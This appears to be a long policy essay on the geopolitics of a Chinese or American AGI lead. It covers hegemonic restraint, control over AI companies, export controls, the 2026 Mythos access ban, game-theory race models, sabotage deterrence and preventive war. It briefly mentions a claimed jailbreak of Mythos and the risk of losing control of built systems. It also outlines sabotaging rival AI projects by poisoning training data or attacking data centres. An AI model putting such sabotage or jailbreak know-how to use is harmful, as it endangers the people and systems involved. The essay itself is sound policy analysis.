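The American nuclear monopoly is limited evidence that a democracy will restrain itself, because it lasted only four years and the United States could not easily have conquered the Soviet Union. It does show that a government with a great advantage may choose not to attack but may still ignore the interests of islanders and its promises to allies.

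AGI could be far more useful to a government than the early atomic bombs. Unlike a bomb, a government could use it to censor newspapers, run a foreign power grid or design better bombs, and could do so every day without killing anyone. With enough chips, the government could also quickly make thousands of copies of a finished model, whereas the United States needed three years to build 50 bombs. AGI could also reduce a leader's dependence on voters, soldiers and officials, which the bomb did not do for American presidents.

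The comparison with 1946 is more reassuring about nuclear-armed rivals. The Soviet Union could not retaliate against American cities then. Today the United States and China can each retaliate against the other, so the first government with AGI would have to be more careful with its main rival than the United States had to be in 1946.

### Whether a dominant power could restrain itself

A dominant power can also do other countries a lot of good. In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economist Charles Kindleberger argued that the depression of the 1930s was so severe partly because no country was both able and willing to keep markets open and lend during a crisis. Britain had become too weak, and the United States was unwilling to take over. Later writers developed this into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that the world economy works best when one country is strong enough to provide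 services that everyone needs.

Bostrom makes a similar case on a larger scale, arguing that a single world authority could stop arms races and prevent a destructive rush to colonise space. It could also prevent extreme inequality, including the kind that would arise if one state used superintelligence to take most of the world's resources. To prevent such inequality, Bostrom would prefer an authority that existed before anyone had that advantage.

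The political scientist John Ikenberry explains in *After Victory* (2001) why a dominant state might choose restraint. He studied the settlements that followed major wars, especially those of 1815, 1919 and 1945. A country that has just won can dominate the others, withdraw, or bind itself to shared rules. If it binds itself, it gives up some gains now, but weaker countries cooperate willingly, and the rules may still benefit it after its power has declined.

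The period after 1945 is the best evidence for this view. The United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion through the Marshall Plan, joined institutions in which smaller countries had a voice, and let West Germany and Japan grow into major competitors. It showed less restraint elsewhere, helping to overthrow elected governments in countries such as Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. Even in the 1990s, when it had no equal, it could not prevent India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons.

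AGI could weaken several of the reasons for restraint that Ikenberry describes.

- **Expecting to decline.** A winner has reason to accept fair rules if it may need their protection later. A government that expected AGI to keep widening its lead would have less reason to.
- **Needing consent.** Forcing other countries to obey has usually cost more than persuading them. Automated surveillance and cheap drones could make force much cheaper.
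- **Needing what others have.** During the Cold War, the United States needed foreign bases, markets and soldiers. AGI and robots could replace some of the work that allies do, though not the land or minerals they own.
- **Openness.** Allies could follow American debates and lobby Congress. They would find it harder to influence decisions that a few officials made in secret with an AGI's advice.

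None of these changes is certain. If the leading country expected others to catch up within a year or two, it would have much the same reasons for restraint as the United States had in 1945. Ikenberry's argument is therefore strong for a modest lead but weak for an overwhelming one. A government with an overwhelming lead might still restrain itself out of principle, but other countries would then be relying on its principles, which could change with its next leader.

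Several countries could also lead together. Amadori and colleagues quote Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" in which democracies hold the upper hand and may keep it. If several democracies each had AGI, they could restrain one another. But if one of them owned the AGI and the others only rented access, the coalition would depend on that country's goodwill. Countries outside the coalition would have little protection in either case.

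### What other countries would lose

The largest international loss would be the end of a system in which several states can check one another. In 1956, after Britain and France invaded Egypt with Israel to take back the Suez Canal, the United States refused to support the falling pound until they pulled out. The United States acted for its own reasons, but Egypt benefited. A few months earlier, the United States and Britain had withdrawn an offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan Dam, and Egypt later got the money from the Soviet Union.

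Bostrom lists other ways that having several states limits the damage a bad government can do. Rivals may overtake it or intervene, its people can leave, and useful technologies can reach it from abroad. More successful countries can also give its people ideas for reform. In 1978, Deng Xiaoping visited Japan and Singapore and saw how far China had fallen behind. In 1989, tens of thousands of East Germans escaped through neighbouring countries, which helped bring down their government. None of this could happen if a single bad government ruled everywhere.

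Countries could lose their independence while keeping their flags, parliaments and elections, and some might be richer than before. But their governments could no longer refuse an important demand, find another supplier or join a rival alliance. Rendall and colleagues describe this as a change in international relations from anarchy, where no authority stands above states, to hierarchy.

The international system could survive considerable inequality between states. If a second country had AGI, or a nuclear-armed rival stayed independent, the leading country would still have to consider how others might respond. Competition between the two might give small states some protection, though the strongest powers could also make deals that harm them. If no independent rival remained, people in the leading country would also lose, because its exiles and dissidents would have nowhere safe to go.

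## Whether it matters that the government is China's

Most countries will not build AGI themselves, so they have to compare a Chinese lead with an American one. People making this comparison often treat three questions as one: which government treats its own people worse, which is more likely to coerce other countries, and which is more likely to correct its mistakes. A government could do badly on one and fairly well on another.

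China has no competitive national elections, and in 2018 it abolished the two-term limit on its presidency, which allowed Xi Jinping to begin a third term in 2023. Its courts answer to the Communist Party, and in 2017 its chief justice, Zhou Qiang, told judges to resist the "erroneous" Western idea of judicial independence. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, gave China 9 points out of 100 for 2020 and the United States 83. But people in Indonesia or Brazil don't live under either government, so repression inside China matters to them mainly as a clue to how the party would use power over foreigners.

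### The party's hold on Chinese companies

A company would probably build China's first AGI, so other countries need to know how easily Beijing could take control of it. The 2017 National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with" state intelligence work. According to Remler, a cybersecurity law that took effect that year requires companies to cooperate with the security services, and AI rules from 2022 and 2023 give officials access to training data and model parameters. The party also has a presence inside companies. In 2021, for example, a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got one of its three board seats.

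American law can also force companies to hand over data, but American companies can fight their government in public. In 2016, Apple refused to write software that would unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, and the FBI dropped its case after finding another way in. In March 2026, a federal court blocked the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*, the court found that the Pentagon was punishing the company for refusing a contract, not protecting national security. A Chinese company that refused to work with the army could not expect such a ruling.

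The difference narrowed in 2026. In June, a national security directive required US agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). In July, CNBC's sources said the administration was now deciding which organisations could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models. The White House calls the arrangement voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. American companies can still sue the government, but those that need its contracts and export licences have good reasons not to.

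The other common argument about Chinese companies concerns military-civil fusion, a policy of removing barriers between civilian research and the armed forces that Beijing made a national priority in 2017. Remler says that practical friction slows the policy, but that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political room to refuse a request from the party. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* replies that Americans largely misunderstand the policy, and that the companies building China's best models are civilian, with few or no military links. This overstates their separation from the military, since the Chinese army buys models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. American forces use commercial models too, but China differs in how little chance a company has of refusing.

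### Amodei's ranking and Anthropic's interest

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, ranks the actors that might use powerful AI to seize or abuse power. He considers their access to AI, the political power they already have, and any history of repression. His order, from most to least worrying, is:

1. **The Chinese Communist Party.** China is second to the United States in AI, the country most likely to overtake it, and already a high-tech surveillance state.
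2. **Democracies that are competitive in AI.** So few people can operate AI tools that a government might get around the safeguards that stop it from turning its army and spies on its own citizens.
3. **Other non-democratic countries with large data centres.** They could seize the data centres and run powerful models on them, but could not advance the technology.
4. **AI companies, including his own.** They have the models, the expertise and many millions of users, but not the legitimacy or infrastructure of a state.

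The list ranks the danger of AI-enabled autocracy anywhere, which differs somewhat from the danger to foreigners. Amodei says the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the party's AI. For democracies, he would absolutely forbid mass propaganda and *domestic* mass surveillance, but that limit would not protect a Kenyan whose messages an American agency was reading. He also wants an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, and would treat some large-scale surveillance and some attacks with autonomous weapons as crimes against humanity. Foreigners would benefit if the strongest governments accepted this taboo, but Amodei concedes that the political climate is unfavorable to international cooperation.

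In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic argues that the political system in which companies build the best AI will shape the rules for everyone, so elected governments should be the ones to shape them. It asks Washington to tighten chip controls, punish distillation and promote exports of American AI. All three measures would help Anthropic sell its models. It also recommends "locking in" American infrastructure abroad to keep Chinese suppliers out, but does not discuss what buyers might lose by being locked in.

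Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* shows that companies have cited the Chinese threat to support opposite policies. Anthropic uses it to argue against selling advanced chips to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling its technology to the world. In 2024, opponents of a Californian AI safety bill said it would let China take the lead. Amodei's own emphasis has also changed. The Cairo Review quotes his warning from 2017, four years before he co-founded Anthropic, that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

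### Which government is likelier to coerce others

China claims Taiwan, islands that Japan administers, most of the South China Sea, and the Indian state of Arunachal Pradesh. A fight on the Indian border in June 2020 killed 20 Indian soldiers and at least four Chinese ones. In June 2024, Chinese coast guard officers carrying knives and axes confronted Philippine navy boats near a disputed reef and seized some of the Filipinos' equipment. A government with better drones and missiles could press all these claims harder.

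Beijing also uses trade to punish countries that offend it. It restricted imports of Norwegian salmon after the imprisoned dissident Liu Xiaobo won the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize. In 2020 it put heavy duties on Australian barley and wine after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid.

Still, repression at home is a poor predictor of aggression abroad. In *Strong Borders, Secure Nation* (2008), the political scientist Taylor Fravel counted 23 territorial disputes involving China since 1949. China offered compromises in 17 of them and used force in six. It last fought a large war in 1979, when it invaded Vietnam.

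Democracies have almost never fought one another, but they have often fought countries that were not democracies. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003. In the first months of 2026 it seized Venezuela's president and, with Israel, went to war with Iran. It has also interfered in democracies. The political scientist Dov Levin counted 81 American attempts to influence foreign elections between 1946 and 2000, compared with 36 by the Soviet Union and Russia. In January 2025, Donald Trump would not rule out using force to take Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, an American ally.

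These records aren't directly comparable, because the United States has had the power to act almost anywhere since 1945, while until recently China could use force only near its borders. Some of China's restraint may therefore come from weakness, which AGI could remove. The American record is a better guide to what a dominant power does, and it includes both the Marshall Plan and the invasion of Iraq.

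The answer also depends on the country. Taiwan, the Philippines, Vietnam and India have much more to fear from a Chinese lead than from an American one, while Cuba and Iran would fear an American lead more. Nigeria and Brazil are far from China and have no territorial dispute with either power, so the most likely danger for them is economic and technological pressure, which the United States has used more widely than China.

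### How the United States has used its technological power

Most international banks need access to dollars, and most makers of advanced chips need American tools or software. This lets Washington make rules for foreign companies. Washington has also used foreign customers' trust in a supplier to spy.

| Date | What the United States did | Effect outside the United States |
|---|---|---|
| **1970–2018** | The CIA secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, at first together with West German intelligence | The CIA could read secret messages from many of the more than 120 countries that bought the machines |
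| **2014** | Prosecutors charged the French bank BNP Paribas with moving money for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba | The bank pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $8.9 billion |
| **2018** | Washington left the Iran nuclear deal and restored its sanctions | Companies such as France's Total left Iran, although the EU still supported the deal |
| **2020** | The Commerce Department required a licence to make chips for Huawei with American technology, even abroad | Taiwan's TSMC stopped supplying one of its largest customers |
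| **October 2022** | New rules restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them | Japan and the Netherlands came under pressure to restrict their own companies |
| **January 2025** | The AI Diffusion Framework exempted 18 close partners and limited how many advanced AI chips most other countries could buy | Poland, Switzerland and India were among the countries facing limits, until Washington withdrew the rule in May |
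| **March 2025** | Washington stopped sharing intelligence and some satellite images with Ukraine for about a week | Ukraine lost information it was using against Russian forces |

Many other governments shared the aims of several of these measures. Sudan's government was responsible for mass killings in Darfur, and Washington introduced the chip rules partly to slow China's military. But some of the harm fell on countries that had no say in the decisions. The Cairo Review says the 2022 rules drew Japan and the Netherlands unwillingly into the contest, and that both continued to resist parts of them.

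Crypto AG, a company based in a neutral country, is the closest precedent for fears about Chinese AI. For decades, governments bought its security machines without knowing that a foreign intelligence service owned the company and had weakened the machines. Nobody has found a deliberate back door of this kind in a Chinese AI model, though a future back door could be very hard to detect.

### Who outside the United States could use Mythos

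Foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026 gives some idea of how an American lead could work. Cybersecurity defenders around the world wanted to check their own software with Mythos Preview, the first of these models. In early April, Anthropic gave access to roughly 50 partners, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Most were American. The White House had asked the company not to distribute the model more widely, according to *AI and cyber risk*, a briefing by the international law firm CMS.

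Britain's AI Security Institute was an early tester of Claude Mythos and had published results by 13 April, according to MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds* (2026). But in late May, British banks still could not use the model to check their own systems, Reuters reports in *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*.

On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Around the same time, it offered access to the EU. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was already on general sale. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To comply, the company shut off both models for every customer, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive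 to suspend access* (2026).

An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the department acted because another company claimed to have found a jailbreak for Mythos. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the US government had strengthened its own security. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak it had seen exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

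Some early users, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept the older Mythos Preview throughout, but ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). On 26 June, the US government let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

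Access to Mythos 5 abroad came back more slowly. In mid-July, only a few banks in Britain had Mythos, mainly the British arms of American lenders, according to an adviser quoted by Seers in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*. ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, three months after the first selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). By then, five months had passed since the release of Mythos Preview, which had been about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. ENISA needs to find flaws before attackers do, so it had lost most of the benefit of having the model early.

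The ban shows that the government put Americans first, because it aimed the ban at foreigners and let Americans back in before anyone else. But the ban was brief and also cut off Americans, so it isn't good evidence that Washington wanted to hurt its allies. The government can do this again, because the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). During the ban, the EU could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, but OpenAI is American too, and its next models also had a restricted release after the government raised concerns.

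The episode made American AI harder to sell as a safe choice. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the sudden ban showed officials no longer cared about the strategy behind America's AI export programme. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, connects the ban with other countries' growing desire for their own AI. In Britain, one of America's closest allies, the government's adviser on AI in banking recommended building relationships with AI companies in countries such as France and China.

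A government running a downloaded Chinese model lost nothing in June. But no Chinese laboratory has yet had a model as far ahead of others at hacking as Mythos Preview was, so it is unknown how the Chinese government would treat foreigners who wanted one.

### Beijing's stated position

The Chinese government says in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system. It opposes technological monopolies, unilateral measures that disrupt the supply of AI, and the use of AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs. In July 2025, it published an action plan that calls AI an international public good. Premier Li Qiang warned at the time that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably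 with its headquarters in Shanghai.

Remler considers this a strategy for spreading state control. He says Beijing wants the United Nations to be the main forum for AI rules because it can build coalitions of developing countries there and keep non-governmental organisations out. Beijing makes state sovereignty the organising principle, which protects governments from outside interference but does little for people threatened by their own government. A small country could still reasonably prefer equal rights for states over rules that Washington writes with a few allies.

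China's behaviour is only partly consistent with what it says. Its companies have given away strong AI models, and in July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, with more than 140 co-sponsors, on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. But China's rare-earth export licences were a unilateral measure of the kind it says it opposes, and leaked documents describe the Beijing company GoLaxy using AI for influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

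Beijing's idea of safe AI may also matter. In September 2026, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a list of AI threats, reproduced in *Why China Will Rule AI* (Gardels, 2026). The first threat listed is that hostile forces could use AI to spread political rumours and stir up confrontation, threatening China's "institutional security". A world AI body that adopted this idea of safety might help governments suppress criticism.

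A country that is behind also benefits when everyone shares technology and nobody can restrict chips, so China's current support for openness is weak evidence of how it would act with a lead. Its conduct with rare earths is better evidence, because it already dominates their supply. It used that dominance much as the United States has used its control over chips.

### What people in other countries think

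Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively. The sample included 28,333 people outside the United States. Between 8 February and 13 May 2026, Pew asked 42,151 adults in 36 countries a broader question about world leaders, according to News Times' *New survey finds decline in trust of US among key allies* (2026). The figures below are medians, or the result in the middle country, so a small country counts as much as India.

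| Question | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2025: trust it to regulate AI effectively** | 53% | 37% | 27% |
| **2026: confidence in its leader to "do the right thing regarding world affairs"** | No single leader | 23% (Trump) | 34% (Xi) |

The AI medians come from dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI*. Opinion varies a good deal between countries. Majorities in Israel, Nigeria, India and Kenya trusted the United States on AI, according to The Media Line's *Global Survey Shows Wide Gaps in Public Trust Toward AI Regulation*. Nigeria and Kenya might be expected to welcome cheap Chinese models, so wanting a supplier's products is probably separate from trusting its government.

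General opinion moved sharply toward China in 2026 (Pew Research Center, *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.*, 2026). People viewed China more favourably than the United States in 25 of the 36 places surveyed, including Canada and Mexico, and the United States more favourably in only six, according to the American public radio station WRVO (2026). The interviews took place while the United States and Israel were starting a war with Iran, and the shift also reflected quarrels between the Trump administration and its allies.

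The 2026 results measure general opinion, so they don't show a preference for Chinese AGI. The AI survey came before both the shift and the ban on foreign access to Mythos 5. Neither survey included a question about who should control a technology that could overpower every other country. Still, they suggest that many people outside the two countries would not regard an American lead as obviously safe. Opinions of America also change faster than its institutions do, so a survey taken under another president might look quite different.

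### Which government is likelier to correct itself

A two-year American lead could fall entirely within one presidency. Other countries would then depend heavily on who was president, and elections might come too late to help them. A 20-year lead would span five presidential elections, so nobody could judge it by the president in office at the start.

Elections are an advantage over that longer period, but a more complicated one than they seem. In a made-up example, each new government has a one-in-five chance of being willing to use AGI to coerce other countries. One leading country gets a new government every four years, and the other keeps the same one for 20 years.

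| Over 20 years | New government every four years | Same government throughout |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of a coercive government at some point** | 67% | 20% |
| **Chance of a coercive government the whole time** | 0.03% | 20% |
| **Average share of the time under one** | 20% | 20% |

If other countries can recover from a few bad years, the system with elections is much safer, because it almost never stays coercive for the whole period. If a single bad government could do permanent damage, such as by seizing power at home and locking in its rule, frequent changes of government create more chances of this. The example assumes that both countries are equally likely to get a coercive government, which many people would dispute. It also treats each government as independent of the last, whereas presidents win re-election and autocrats sometimes change their minds.

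China does reverse policies that become too damaging. It abandoned its strict Covid controls in December 2022, soon after protests in several cities, and removed its duties on Australian barley in 2023, after relations with a new Australian government improved. But nobody outside the party could force either change. Gardels writes that power in China is "nearly impossible ever to lose", and thinks this will help the party keep AI under control. That permanence also means a foreign government on bad terms with the party may have no friendlier successor to wait for.

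The United States has more ways to correct itself than China does, but they may weaken. Freedom House's score for the country fell from 94 for 2010 to 83 for 2020, and Amodei says safeguards are gradually eroding in some democracies. These safeguards also work mainly for Americans. The March court ruling protected an American company, and the June ban on foreigners ended after talks between that company and the US government, in which foreigners had no vote or hearing.

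Even so, a foreign government has more options in Washington than in Beijing. It can lobby Congress, work with American companies that want its business, or wait for the opposition to win an election. In Beijing it would have to persuade the Communist Party leadership, which no opposition party can replace.

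## What other countries could do, and the risk of war

Most ways of preventing a Chinese lead in AGI, or making one less dangerous, work only for countries that already have some control over the technology. The United States has the most options. Its allies can use several measures with American help, while countries allied with neither the United States nor China mostly have to act together or through international agreements.

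| Response | United States | US allies | States allied to neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip export controls** | Designs most of the best AI chips | A few make essential parts and machines | Can enforce or evade other countries' rules |
| **Racing to stay ahead** | Has the leading laboratories | Can add money, chips and researchers | Too far behind |
| **Threatened sabotage** | Has the hackers and missiles | A few have skilled hackers | Almost none could try |
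| **Shared computing** | Does not need it | Europe has the largest plans | Possible, with imported chips |
| **Agreed limits** | Can block or rescue an agreement | Can draft rules and help inspect | Can vote, host inspectors and demand a say |

### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 makes this harder. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. For example, a data centre owner in Malaysia may now need US permission to use Nvidia chips for a Chinese customer.

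Controls like these mostly delay a rival rather than stop it, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. If the amount needed halved every eight months and China had a tenth of America's computing power, a Chinese laboratory that knew the same methods could train the same model about 27 months later. Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average, so their makers have evidently found ways around much of the shortage. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and chip controls would then do very little.

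American policy has also been inconsistent. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has loosened its export controls several times, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Controls also work best before a lead appears. If China already had an AGI running on chips it owned, a ban on new sales could limit the number of copies but could not take the AGI away.

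### Racing to stay ahead

Racing means trying to build AGI as fast as possible, before China does. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a large American lead would also help with safety, because the United States could use part of that lead for extra safety work and then negotiate an international agreement from a position of strength.

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in this race: the United States might lose, the race might start a war, or either country might lose control of what it built. They also doubt that the later steps of Aschenbrenner's plan would happen, in which China lets the United States reach superintelligence without attacking and Washington then wants a safety agreement. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the right goals.

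A race also makes everyone's safety depend on the least careful competitor. If five laboratories each had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance of at least one releasing it would be about 41 percent.

Rendall and colleagues aren't convinced that China is racing. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations linked to the United States promote almost all the talk of a Chinese race to superintelligence. This is only moderately reassuring, because a government could keep a serious project secret. But a very large secret project would use up chips that Chinese companies badly need, and someone would probably notice. Rendall and colleagues worry more that American talk of a race will persuade Beijing to start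 one.

### RAND's model of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, use game theory to work out when two countries could both hold back. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety, without knowing what the other has chosen. Exactly one of them builds AGI first. The model has four quantities:

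- A is the value of being first.
- B is the value of being second, since the second country can still adopt the other's AGI.
- c is the harm to both countries if either one accelerates, for example through misuse, war or loss of control.
- x is the chance that a country gets AGI first if it holds back while the other accelerates. It is less than a half.

If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that accelerates while its rival holds back gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. Holding back is therefore stable only if

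c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

The table uses made-up values, with A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25. The gain from accelerating alone is then 20, before subtracting the harm.

| Average result for one country | Harm c = 10 | Harm c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both countries hold back** | 60 | 60 |
| **It accelerates and its rival holds back** | 70 | 50 |
| **It holds back and its rival accelerates** | 30 | 10 |
| **Both countries accelerate** | 50 | 30 |

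If the harm is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. So both accelerate and each gets 50, although each would have got 60 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the harm is 30, neither country wants to accelerate while the other holds back. But each would still accelerate if it expected the other to, because it would suffer the harm anyway and accelerating would improve its chance of winning.

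The model implies that a country should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival is also holding back is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B) / c. With a harm of 30, that threshold is two-thirds. Even two governments that fear a disaster will race if neither can see what the other is doing, so Abraham and colleagues put great weight on verification.

B is positive in the model, which may be too optimistic. A country that expected its rival to dominate it might think coming second is worse than a world without AGI. If B were −100, the gain from accelerating alone would rise from 20 to 50, and neither level of harm in the table would stop the race. This suggests that a leader could reduce the pressure to race by convincing others that they would be safe in second place.

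In a second version, AGI may take many rounds to arrive, and each country can respond to what the other did in the last round. They might both hold back on the understanding that if one ever accelerates, the other will too, permanently. Let p be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. If the countries' profits from ordinary AI are the same at either pace, this arrangement is stable when

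c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B)

With a harm of 10, the two countries in the table could now hold back as long as the chance of AGI arriving in the next round was below a half. A country that cheats has an advantage only until its rival responds, so cheating is worthwhile if AGI is likely to arrive before then. An agreement would therefore be hardest to keep when AGI seemed near. Faster development may also bring higher profits in the meantime, which would add to the temptation to cheat.

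Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same payoffs and the same beliefs about the risks. But China is more interested in using AI widely, so it might lose less by coming second. The model also leaves out the rest of the world, which would suffer much of the harm from a rushed AGI.

### Threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to stop one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government would begin by spying on the project. It could then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail, and later openly attack the power and cooling systems of the project's data centre. As a last resort, it could bomb the data centre.

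Some analysts think a large AGI project would be hard to protect from rivals. Building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. If every government knew this, none would have much reason to start a bid for dominance that rivals were sure to ruin.

To keep such a standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear in advance which actions would provoke which responses. They also want data centres built far from cities, and inspections to distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. AI systems might carry out the inspections and report only whether a site was following the rules, which would protect the site's secrets.

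Relying on sabotage has several problems. Secret sabotage works best when nobody notices it, but a threat deters only if the other side knows about it. Training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, so a government might mistake a software bug for an attack and retaliate. The same chips can run a bank's customer service and train an AGI, so it is hard to tell when a project has gone too far. Once a model exists, its owner can also copy it to other sites. In RAND's simulations of economic dominance, measures taken after an intelligence explosion had begun usually failed.

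Beijing and Washington could each credibly threaten to hack the other's data centres. A threat to bomb them is much less credible, because both countries have nuclear weapons. Smaller countries couldn't make either threat, but those that host American or Chinese data centres could have targets on their territory.

### How fear of a lead could start a war

The commitment problem can push a government that expects a rival to overtake it into preventive war, which means attacking while it still has a good chance of winning. In 1914, German generals feared that by about 1917 Russia's rearmament would make it too strong to defeat. Historians disagree about how much this fear caused the First World War. Germany's plan of attack went through Belgium, which was neutral.

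The decision can be written as a simple comparison. Let d be the chance that the rival will gain dominance and use it, L the loss if that happens, s the chance that an attack would prevent it, and W the cost of the war. Attacking looks worthwhile if

d × s × L > W

Suppose a government counts being dominated as a loss of 100 and a limited war as a loss of 10, and thinks an attack has an even chance of working. It would then attack if it thought the chance of domination was above 20 percent. If it expected a nuclear war, with a loss of 100 or more, it would not attack however likely domination seemed. The risk of an attack is therefore greatest when leaders believe they can keep a war small.

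Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that anyone would go to war over AGI. Many leaders still think of superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might also fail to stop the other side's project, and it is hard to imagine either power starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues think a government might risk nuclear war if its rival's AI was clearly in the middle of an intelligence explosion, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

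A race could make war more likely in other ways. AI is harder to count or measure than missiles, so each side might expect to win. One side might enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already hacked its military systems. Faster weapons would leave leaders less time to think. A weaker country might also let machines make its launch decisions, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system.

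Taiwan is the most obvious place for such a war to start. The fighting would probably spread to Japan, which hosts American bases that China would want to destroy. Countries much further away would lose trade, shipping and Taiwan's chips.

### How a leader could bind itself

Patell and Guest consider how the United States could reduce the risk of preventive war by convincing its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if it gained the power to do so. A government with bad intentions would promise this too if it had nothing to lose by doing so, so they examine four kinds of cost that might make the promise more believable.

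- **Tying hands.** Breaking the promise later would be costly, for example to the country's reputation.
- **Sunk costs.** The government spends something now and never gets it back.
- **Instalment costs.** It keeps paying in future, whatever it does.
- **Reducible costs.** It pays now and recovers the money only if it keeps its word.

Rivals would learn very little from sunk and instalment costs. A government that planned to dominate others would gladly accept them, because it would have even more to gain from avoiding an early attack. The other two could work, but only if the penalty for breaking the promise outweighed the gains from domination. Rivals would also have to worry that a government might make a sincere promise and then change its mind, or lose power to a government that never agreed with the promise.

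A government could go further and give up the ability to dominate others. It could build AI that lacked certain skills, such as designing weapons for a disarming strike, or train it to refuse such requests even from the government's own military. Developers can't yet do either reliably, and rivals would have to check that no secret system existed. Even an AI limited to civilian research might discover something with military uses or help build a successor without the same limits.

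Patell and Guest also suggest changes to American institutions. Congress could insist on being consulted before any first strike, tighten the rules for covert action, and stop the Pentagon from hiding some AI weapons programmes from most members of the committees that oversee it. More speculatively, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country, use them remotely, and let that country seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. If it were powerful enough, the United States might take the chips back by force, but it would have to do so at the same moment as it attacked the rival.

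Patell and Guest write only about the United States. Some of their measures would work less well for China, while China has at least one option that American companies mostly avoid.

| Measure | From Washington | From Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| **Public promise** | The next president could drop it | The party could drop it without a public debate, though China has kept its stated policy of never using nuclear weapons first since 1964 |
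| **Legislative check on attacks** | Some value, though presidents often use force without asking Congress | Almost none, because the legislature does not vote against the party leadership |
| **AI that refuses to help dominate others** | Rivals could read the published rules but not check the military's own version | The same problem, with fewer journalists and courts to expose a breach |
| **Chips held abroad** | Believable if the host could really seize them | Believable too, but China has few advanced chips to spare |
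| **Publishing model weights** | Companies rarely do this with their best models | Companies often do, and they cannot take a published model back |

Publishing a model's weights may be the most believable reassurance China could offer, because it would give every country a copy. But it wouldn't commit China to publishing the next model, and it would also give criminals a copy.

Partial reassurance could be enough to keep a rival from attacking. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt whether AI can bring decisive power, whether the United States is about to get that power, and whether the United States would use it against the rival. If the rival thought each of these was 70 percent likely, assuming the earlier ones were true, the chance of all three would be about 34 percent. If reassurance lowered only the last to 40 percent, the chance of all three would fall to just under 20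 percent, which is where attacking stopped being worthwhile in the example above.

### Coalitions and shared computing

Smaller countries could pool their money to buy computing power, so that neither China nor the United States could cut off their AI. The largest such plan is European. In November 2026, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said Europe plans seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion.

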